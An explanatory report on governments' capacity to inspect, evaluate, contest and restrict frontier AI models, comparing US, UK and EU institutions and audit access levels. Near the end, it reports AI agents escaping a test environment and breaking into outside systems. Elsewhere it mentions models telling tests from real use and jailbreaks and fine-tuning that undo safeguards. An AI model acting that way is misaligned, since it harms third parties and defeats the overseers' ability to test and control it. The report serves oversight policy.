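# State Capacity to Inspect, Evaluate and Contest AI Systems

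## What state capacity means and who knows what about an AI model

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. It differs from legal authority, which is the right to make them. A legislature can set a limit on factory smoke, but the limit has no effect until someone has the instruments to measure smoke and the staff to visit factories. Advanced artificial intelligence presents the same problem. Governments have begun to acquire legal powers over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable in existence, and over their developers, the companies that train those models and decide when to release them. Whether these powers have any effect depends on a narrower kind of state capacity called oversight capacity. This is the ability to find out what a model does, test it, dispute its developer's claims about it, and make the developer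 change course.

The idea of state capacity has its roots in historical sociology. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrated despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded. The emperors of China and Rome had almost unlimited despotic power but weak means of exercising it at a distance. Modern democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot execute an opponent, but their tax offices can assess and tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

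State capacity, as the term is used today, is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, an essay on American government, defines it as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". It matches Mann's despotic power less closely. An AI law passed after hearings and lobbying gives a government power to decide, but the law is itself negotiated, and Mann's despotic power covers only decisions made without negotiation. His account of logistics applies better. He traced infrastructural power to techniques such as literacy, standard weights and measures, and fast communication, and he noted that none of them belongs to the state alone. In AI, developers hold the computing power and much of the expertise that testing needs.

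*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) gives some idea of how far the US government can fall short of its legal duties. Lawrence, Cui and Ho went line by line through three binding measures and listed every instruction to an official, 45 requirements in all. The measures were a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI inside federal agencies, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. In October and November 2022, they searched the public record for proof that agencies had met each requirement, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was vague.

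The researchers could confirm that agencies had met 11 of the 45 requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline on seven more, and for 26 the researchers could not tell from the record. (Those counts add up to 44, and the paper gives the confirmed share as roughly 27 percent, which fits 12 better than 11. Its abstract gives only "fewer than 40 percent".) One requirement is closely related to the oversight of companies. The 2019 order told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan, and White House guidance told them to list in it their legal authority over AI and the AI-related information they collect from the firms they regulate. Of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought were probably covered, five had posted a plan. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The health department's listed 11 statutes and more than 30 collections of information, so the task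 was feasible for an agency that put work into it.

The study has limits. Most of the 45 requirements concern the government's own use and promotion of AI, and an agency that complied without publicizing it would count as unverified. The design also cannot separate a shortage of capacity from other possible causes. The drafting was vague about which agencies had to comply (the researchers asked and got no answer), and a president issued one of the orders with weeks left in office. Some agencies published their overdue documents after the findings came out. Still, the measures were binding, many had deadlines, and for most of them nobody outside government could establish that the work had been done. Pahlka describes a similar result with a different cause. A federal security law lets software teams choose from some three hundred safeguards, but nervous senior officials routinely insist on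 all of them, so teams spend time on paperwork that they should have spent on testing.

Those agencies had only to describe themselves. A government that oversees a frontier model needs facts that a private company holds.

### What the developer knows at each step

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an information asymmetry. The report is a synthesis of the research, with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The size of the asymmetry changes as a model moves from training through internal use, testing and release to later updates.

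In pre-training, a model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. The developer knows what went into the data, what it filtered out and which safety problems came up, but outsiders usually get a limited description. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, such as trade secrets and security, though secrecy can also hide unlicensed material. The missing details matter for safety because researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, and an outsider who has not seen the filter cannot judge how well it worked. Repeating the training to find out would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

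Developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the internal version can differ from the product. Companies often run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and outside research, but none of these sources is available for an internal model. A regulator can hardly demand documents about a system it doesn't know exists.

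Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what outsiders would need to be told: how much more capable the internal model is than the public ones, which tasks it does, how long it runs without human direction, what share of the changes to the training process an expert reviews, and who has access. Developers volunteer some of this information, but they choose what to disclose and when. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development and had reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

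Testing overlaps with both of these steps. The developer runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, and has people or software attack the model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. It then publishes a company safety report, usually in the form of a system card, that describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of danger. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Readers of the safety report see only the results the developer chose to publish, while the developer can also consult the full records, including any tests it ran but left out.

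Release narrows the gap between what developers and outsiders know about a model more than any other step, because outsiders can then use the model and compare findings. But they usually use it through a system in which the developer has combined one or more models with filters, tools and an interface. When the system refuses a request, the user often cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what would happen if the filter failed.

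What outsiders learn about a model becomes outdated as the developer updates it. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release and connecting them to new tools and sources of information, but a test result describes only the version tested. The developer knows what it has changed since the test. Kwon and Casper point out that, under the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the developer also judges whether a change is "material" enough to call for a new assessment.

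Some facts about a model are unknown even to its developer. Bengio and colleagues rightly treat gaps in the science as a separate problem from information asymmetry, because disclosure does not close them. Researchers often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A government that obtained all of a developer's files would face the same uncertainty and would need to run its own tests to reduce it.

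### Four abilities and one claim about a weapon

This report refers often to three public bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

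Suppose a developer states in its safety report that its new model cannot help an amateur make a chemical weapon. A government that wants to check this claim first needs inspection, which means obtaining documents, logs, testimony and system access that the developer would otherwise keep to itself. In this case, it needs the records behind the claim (who the amateurs were, what they had to do and how long they had) and, ideally, the model without its filters. How much a government may demand depends on its laws.

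Evaluation is testing a system by a stated method to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For the weapon claim, officials might give two groups of amateurs the same harmless stand-in task, let only one group use the model, and measure the difference in their results, called uplift. The method is still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments on CAISSI's draft guide to measuring uplift until 22 February 2027. A cheaper approach is to ask the model chemistry questions directly. The company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for this purpose, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

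Contestation means challenging a developer's claim with evidence in a setting where the developer must answer. For example, officials may present a result that conflicts with a claim in the safety report, and the developer must then defend, correct or withdraw the claim. Intervention means requiring the developer to change, restrict, delay or withdraw the system, for example by making it hold back a release until the safeguards improve.

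Any one of these can fail while the other three work. Without inspection, officials may test the public product carefully, find that it refuses every chemistry question, and endorse a claim that is true only of its filter. Access to non-public material has helped in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their safeguards. The government testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

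Banking offers an example of inspection without evaluation. The Basel II rules required internationally active banks to disclose their internal risk models to regulators. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the regulators lacked the technical capacity to assess whether those models did what the banks claimed, and that the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008. A government could likewise receive the complete record of a developer's weapon tests and have nobody able to judge whether the amateurs in them had a fair chance of succeeding.

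The United States now evaluates AI models with little public contestation. CAISI tests models but has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. Officials may well challenge developers in private, and the work on jailbreaks suggests that private findings can lead to repairs. But scientists and legislators cannot compare the developer's claim with the government's result.

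The ability to intervene can also be missing. Officials may have the records, a sound test and a public finding that amateurs did far better with the model, and the developer may still disagree and release it. CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements, and the tasks that NIST lists for it include no power to hold a model back, so another part of the government would have to act. Conversely, a government with ample power to intervene but none of the other abilities could order any model off the market, but would have to guess which one to remove.

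### Six conditions in place of four

Engin and colleagues study the wider question of how states govern digital systems and use them to govern. They divide capacity differently, into six "ability conditions", each something that a governing institution must be able to do.

| Condition | What it asks of a government | Nearest match among the four abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Deploy digital systems as tools of government | None |
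| Understand | Comprehend what a system is doing and why | Evaluation, in part |
| Inspect | Verify independently how a system behaves | Inspection and evaluation together |
| Contest | Challenge an operator's claims | Contestation |
| Enforce | Verify compliance and detect evasion | Inspection and evaluation, in part |
| Adapt | Anticipate change and update its own capacity | None |

In the table of conditions, "enforce" covers only catching a developer that breaks a rule, not what happens next. A regulator could therefore meet that condition and still have no means of stopping a release, so intervention should be listed separately. There is also good reason to split what Engin and colleagues call inspection into two, since the Basel regulators had only one half of it.

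The list of four abilities leaves out "use", "understand" and "adapt". It omits "use" because running AI well inside government is a different job from checking a developer's claims. Omitting "understand" is defensible as long as nobody, including developers, can reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, since a government that had to meet that standard first would never begin. But the omission does mean settling for knowledge of how a model behaved under test. Omitting "adapt" is harder to defend, because all four abilities need continual renewal and the list doesn't show this. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and developers keep changing their products, so a government that could evaluate the weapon claim this year may be unable to do so next year even if it loses no staff.

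It also leaves out legitimacy, the basis on which a government can justify its authority and answer for it. Engin and colleagues treat legitimacy as the other half of governing well. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". A government could be strong in all four abilities and use them to punish a developer whose politics it disliked.

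## How oversight differs from promoting AI use and building an AI industry

Governments also have goals for AI that have little to do with checking developers. Adoption policy aims to get people, companies and public services to use AI. Industrial strategy aims to have some of the chips, data centres, models or AI companies in the country. Ministers often announce these goals together with oversight, under labels such as "capability" or "readiness", but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

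| | Adoption | Industrial strategy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wide and productive use of AI | A domestic share of AI production | The ability to check developers and restrain them |
| Typical spending | Licences, training, trials in public services | Company investments, data centres, research grants | Testers, secure computing, inspectors, lawyers |
| Measure of success | Number of users, hours saved | Investment, jobs, market share | Problems found, claims corrected, systems changed |
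| Relation to companies | Customer | Investor or host | Examiner |

Britain promotes AI use, supports a domestic AI industry and oversees AI systems. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, took the lead on AI adoption across the civil service, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, invests in domestic firms, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* (2026). As part of oversight, UK AISI tests models.

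The three aims conflict most visibly when a system fails a test. If testers find that a model leaks confidential data, the oversight team has done its job, but the adoption team's project is delayed and the investment team's partner is unhappy. Oversight is also the hardest of the three to measure, since a year without findings could mean that developers were careful or that testers missed problems.

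### A test for mixed programmes

Many programmes serve more than one aim, and their names are a poor guide to which ones. It helps to ask whether a programme could produce a finding that a company does not want, and whether the state could act on that finding. For a course that teaches civil servants to use a chatbot, the answer to both questions is no. A laboratory that measures whether models can break into computer networks can produce unwelcome findings, but it contributes to oversight only if somebody with power over the developer receives them.

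A national computing centre is harder to classify. The US National AI Research Resource, which has run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 29 to 0 in June for a bill to write it into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies. An academic with enough computing power could test a downloadable model and publish a result that its developer dislikes. But no official would have to read the result, and the academic could not load a closed model onto a public machine without the developer's help. The centre therefore provides a resource that oversight needs, but does not itself carry out oversight. That would change if the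 government reserved machine time for its own testers and gave them access to closed models.

Government purchasing does better on the test. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main US federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. If an evaluation goes badly, the government can decline to buy without needing a new law. This gives only narrow protection, because a buyer mostly checks whether a product is secure and reliable enough for office work, and a model could pass that check and still help someone make a weapon. The developer could also keep selling a rejected model to everyone else. The threat not to buy also weakens once thousands of officials depend on the product.

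### Testing bodies with several jobs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tests AI systems and serves as the industry's contact point in government. When it was the US AI Safety Institute, its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new mission without mentioning public safety or individual rights. It focuses the tests on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also makes the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government and gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation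 of American technologies by foreign governments".

FedScoop judged at the time that the centre's main role looked more or less the same, which seems fair for its testing of dangerous capabilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the September 2026 order that led to the centre's latest name, in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Apart from that substitution, the NIST mission statement hardly differs from the 2025 text. The centre's purpose had changed in 2025, and Lutnick could make that change by announcement because no statute fixed the mission. A second bill from Obernolte would write the centre into law under yet another name, and the House committee backed it unanimously.

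CAISSI can produce unwelcome findings, as its work on jailbreaks showed. Its public record is less reassuring, because the recent assessments that NIST lists include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. American competitors welcome criticism of a Chinese model, so it is weak evidence that CAISSI would publish equally damaging results about an American company. Its duty to resist foreign regulation adds to the doubt, because an official who argues abroad that American models need no further rules has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous one. CAISSI also cannot hold back a model's release itself.

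Britain separated oversight from promotion more cleanly when it set up its AI Safety Institute. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had three jobs: safety research, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety work would move to the institute, while the other two jobs would stay with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

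The UK AI Safety Institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. Ministers still expected it to promote AI to some extent, by making the technology safer and thereby increasing adoption and Britain's stake in it.

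In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work would not change. However, the 2023 plan had included tests for biased outputs and effects on democracy, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) excludes bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. The same announcement gave the institute a role in increasing AI use across the economy. The AI Security Institute's *About us* (undated) describes its current mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and does not mention increasing AI use.

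The government announced the new name together with an agreement under which Anthropic would explore uses of its Claude models in public services. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July 2025. According to OpenAI, it covers the use of AI in government and business, possible routes to new infrastructure, and a technical information-sharing programme with UK AISI. One ministry was therefore seeking OpenAI as an investor and supplier while asking it for information to judge its models. UK AISI could still reach a conclusion OpenAI disliked, but OpenAI could then stop sharing information, because the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

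Britain mixed AI oversight and promotion further in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the science department and moved AI strategy, public-sector adoption and UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also helps govern the Sovereign AI Fund, and Raconteur names Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, as an example of the firms the fund was set up to invest in. Britain's model testers therefore sit in a department with an interest in the corporate family of a leading developer. The move could also strengthen oversight, because alarming results now have a shorter path to the prime minister. The net effect will depend on whether the officials in charge of investment can delay or soften what the testers report.

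### Whether promotion builds oversight or weakens it

Supporters of combining the roles can argue that using and promoting AI gives a government skills, computing power and bargaining strength that it also needs for oversight. A government that uses AI has to hire people who understand it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions adopting AI should permanently monitor what models can do and have rules for restricting a system if certain abilities or incidents appear. A supercomputer that a ministry bought to help start-ups can also run safety tests. A government that offers AI companies contracts, land and electricity can ask for access to their models in return.

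Each benefit has limits. Running a chatbot in a benefits office teaches officials about errors, contracts and data protection, but very little about measuring whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Xavier synthesised his proposal from other research and did not test it in any institution. As for bargaining, the OpenAI memorandum concerned expanding an existing partnership with UK AISI. Britain had some access before it discussed infrastructure, so the deal may have increased that access but did not create it.

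The opposing argument is that promoting AI makes officials reluctant to act against AI companies, because they would lose by it. A minister who has announced a company's new data centre will be reluctant to announce that its model is dangerous. If public services run on the model, withdrawing it also disrupts them. The company can then resist without lobbying anyone, since officials already know what they would lose in a dispute. Diplomacy can create a similar pressure. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom (2025) lists the promotion of AI exports alongside the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI, whose shared mission is to "promote secure AI innovation". A report that damaged confidence in a leading export would serve the partnership but hinder export promotion.

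### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration

The United States has tried to separate promotion from safety regulation before, once by dividing an agency and once by rewriting its duties.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and license its reactors. Promotion gave it technical strength, including national laboratories and many of the country's reactor experts. In 1970 and 1971, engineers at its Idaho test station simulated a burst cooling pipe in a small model of a reactor, and the emergency cooling water failed to reach the core. The AEC's promotional spending had made possible a finding that reactor manufacturers did not want.

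The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim reactor safety criteria in 1971, but at long public hearings over the next two years, experts from its own laboratories doubted that the criteria were adequate. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and its priority was the breeder, a new type of reactor. In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from that division.

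Congress abolished the AEC the following year. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its own research office, and gave reactor development and the laboratories to a separate energy agency. Congress was concerned about the conflict of interest, but after the oil crisis it also wanted a single agency to develop energy technology. The split did not change attitudes at once, because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

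The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double duty from 1958, to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had recommended in an internal report that the agency consider making the airline prove again that it was fit to operate. The FAA had an unwelcome finding and the legal power to act on it, but did not act before the crash. Its duty to promote aviation may have been the reason, but poor communication inside the agency and the strain of supervising a fast-growing airline would explain how it handled the report at least as well.

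In October 1996, Congress deleted "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety and security its highest priorities. But the FAA kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address public suspicion of a conflict, not to alter the agency's organisation or functions. The FAA later certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019. The crashes are some evidence against relying on this kind of amendment, though they happened more than twenty years later and do not prove that it achieved nothing.

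These histories support both sides of the argument. The AEC's promotional work funded the expertise behind the cooling test, but its promotional managers then controlled the research that should have followed. For AI, this favours letting testers use the computers and skills that promotion pays for, while keeping the officials who try to attract companies away from testing budgets and results. It also suggests that a new name or mission statement matters less than who can stop a study or suppress a report.

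### What national AI indexes measure

Many of the international indices that governments can use to judge their progress on AI mix oversight with promoting AI use and building an AI industry. The OECD.AI Index, for example, measures how far governments have carried out the OECD's recommendations for trustworthy AI. Xavier lists its dimensions as research and development, infrastructure, governance, accessibility and policy environment. Data centres and research therefore count towards the total along with governance. This is reasonable for an index of general readiness, but it makes the total a poor guide to whether a state could dispute a developer's safety claim.

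A newer assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), comes much closer to measuring oversight. It examines 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Its 22 indicators cover six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Each country receives one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest).

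The tier rules put unusual weight on action. For the indicator on controlling the deployment of AI, a country cannot reach either of the top two tiers unless an authority has actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. A law that permits suspension is insufficient. Only about a fifth of the countries reached those tiers, which Qiao and colleagues treat as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The results for other indicators show the same slope from writing rules to applying them:

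| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety auditing | Fewer than 40% |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | About a quarter |
| Control of deployment | About a fifth |

However, these figures describe countries, and a country's abilities may belong to its companies rather than its government. For adversarial testing, the researchers check whether "domestic institutions" have published results for specific models, and they accept developers' own system cards as evidence. A country could therefore earn a high tier largely from what its companies and universities publish, even if its government had never tested a model. The ratings can also understate the abilities of a government that tests in secret,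 because the researchers record "No" when they find no public evidence.

Qiao and colleagues deliberately publish no overall scores or rankings, so countries have no rank to compare with their place on a readiness index. Even if they did, the two rankings might look alike simply because both reflect national wealth. The 13 high-income countries in the sample have the strongest arrangements overall, and rich countries can also afford the most computing power and research.

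Britain illustrates the difference. Its supercomputers and Sovereign AI Fund would raise its score on an index of infrastructure and research. UK AISI's published tests of models and agents should place it in a high tier for adversarial testing under Qiao and colleagues' criteria. But however much testing it does, Britain can reach the top two tiers for control of deployment only if a British authority has used its power to restrict an AI system.

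## Inspection: obtaining information and access

An authority has to inspect an AI system before it can justify restricting the system. How much access the authority has inside the company determines which claims it can check.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Grey-box access lies in between, and might let an auditor see, for example, how probable the model rated each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the company's work on the model,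 such as its code, training data, documents and internal test results.

In practice an inspector could ask for seven things, from the shallowest to the deepest:

| What the inspector gets | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as safety reports and users' findings | Whether the developer's statements fit together and match what users see | Whether the developer left out bad results |
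| Query access | Whether the product refuses the requests the inspector tries | Whether it would refuse all others, and whether the model or a filter is refusing |
| Access with safeguards removed | What the model can do if the filters fail | Abilities that training has hidden but not erased |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether hidden abilities return after fine-tuning, and how the model stands up to the strongest attacks | What the developer knew, and why it made its choices |
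| Training records | What data went in, what the developer filtered out, which behaviour it rewarded | What the finished model does inside the company |
| Logs of internal use | What the model did at work and who was watching | Anything that nobody recorded or that someone altered |
| Staff interviews | Who knew what, when, and where the records are | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

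In the earlier example, a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur make a chemical weapon. An inspector with query access can disprove this by finding one prompt that produces real help. Proving the claim is much harder because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the auditor makes further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

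An inspector who removes the safeguards can learn whether the refusals came from the model or from a filter around it. But a model that refuses without its filters may still have dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models on a small number of harmful examples and almost entirely undid their safety training. An inspector who can fine-tune the model in this way can find out whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model not to show it. This matters most if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

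Access to a model's internals also produces better attacks. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an openly available model, then tried them on the closed products. These attacks often look like gibberish, so an inspector typing prompts by hand would be unlikely to find them.

White-box access could also give some evidence that a problem is absent, which queries cannot do. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor queries a model and finds no examples of it pandering to users' politics. The auditor would have stronger evidence that it does not pander if they also could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal. The methods for reading activations are imperfect, so a regulator should treat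 such a result as one piece of evidence among several.

To learn how a problem arose, an inspector also needs the training data and internal records. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test reports can show whether a developer knew of a flaw and what it did about it, which testing the model cannot reveal.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, works whatever the model's internal design, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries fewer risks for the developer. This conflicts less with Casper and colleagues' view than the two titles suggest, because the minimum access an audit needs may not be sufficient. Queries may well be enough to support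 a claim about what the public product does, but not a claim about what a model could do if stolen or how carefully a company developed it.

### What access costs the developer

Developers have two serious objections to deep access. Inspectors could leak trade secrets to competitors, and they could leak the model's weights. Leaked weights are worse for everyone else, because nobody can get them back and whoever has them can remove the safeguards. Inspection also takes up the time of staff who understand the system, often during a crisis.

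Casper and colleagues describe three sorts of protection. The technical sort, which they call "de facto white-box" access, keeps the weights on the developer's servers and lets auditors run their analyses through an interface. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Developers therefore need a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to rule on the objections.

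With physical safeguards, inspectors come to a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach and has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards borrow from financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditor.

Casper and colleagues argue that, with these measures, auditors need not pose a greater risk than the developer's own staff, whom rivals regularly try to recruit. This argument is persuasive for trade secrets but less so for model weights if a government wants its own copies, because an office that held models from several developers would be an obvious target for foreign spies. On-site inspection avoids this problem but gives the company more control over what inspectors see and when.

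Companies have also opposed deep access as unnecessary. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The final law allows the EU to ask for source code.

### Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act

Until August 2026, the European Commission had access to frontier models only when developers agreed, and not all of them did. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic was less forthcoming about its Mythos model. It offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency but, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament,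 reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, it would make sure to get access to Mythos if needed.

Those powers took effect on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient.

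Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office demand technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on models and other material relevant to compliance (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request. The developer must answer by the Commission's deadline and risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer (Bluenote Logic, *Power to request documentation and information*). The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can also ask the Commission to send a request. At least a third of the panel's members must support this, and the AI Office may refuse (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

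Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly instead of relying on the developer's answers. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists two alternative grounds for an evaluation. The office may check whether the developer is complying, if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground does not require the information to be insufficient, so in an emergency the office would not have to wait for an inadequate response from the developer.

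The Commission may appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations. It may demand access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries, or through other technical means, including source code. According to Bluenote Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, each demand must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

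The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, settled much of what "other technical means" covers. Access can extend to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. Evaluators can also be allowed to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, or for more. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a developer that could watch their queries would learn what they were looking for and could spoil the test.

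The same regulation also protects the developer. Experts must keep trade secrets confidential and follow suitable security protocols, and the developer may object if it thinks an expert lacks independence. In judging independence, the Commission considers shared staff or resources and any contract with a developer during at least the twelve months before the evaluation. The independence rule is reasonable, but it could count against some of the most capable candidates, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with developers.

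Formally, the AI Office can obtain most of the levels of access in the table, including the deepest kinds of access to the model. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials may also question company staff.

### The first requests and the agent incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes a document titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties to assess and reduce that risk. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Writing to so many companies at once gave the office a basis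 for comparing them and meant no developer could read a request as an accusation.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report.

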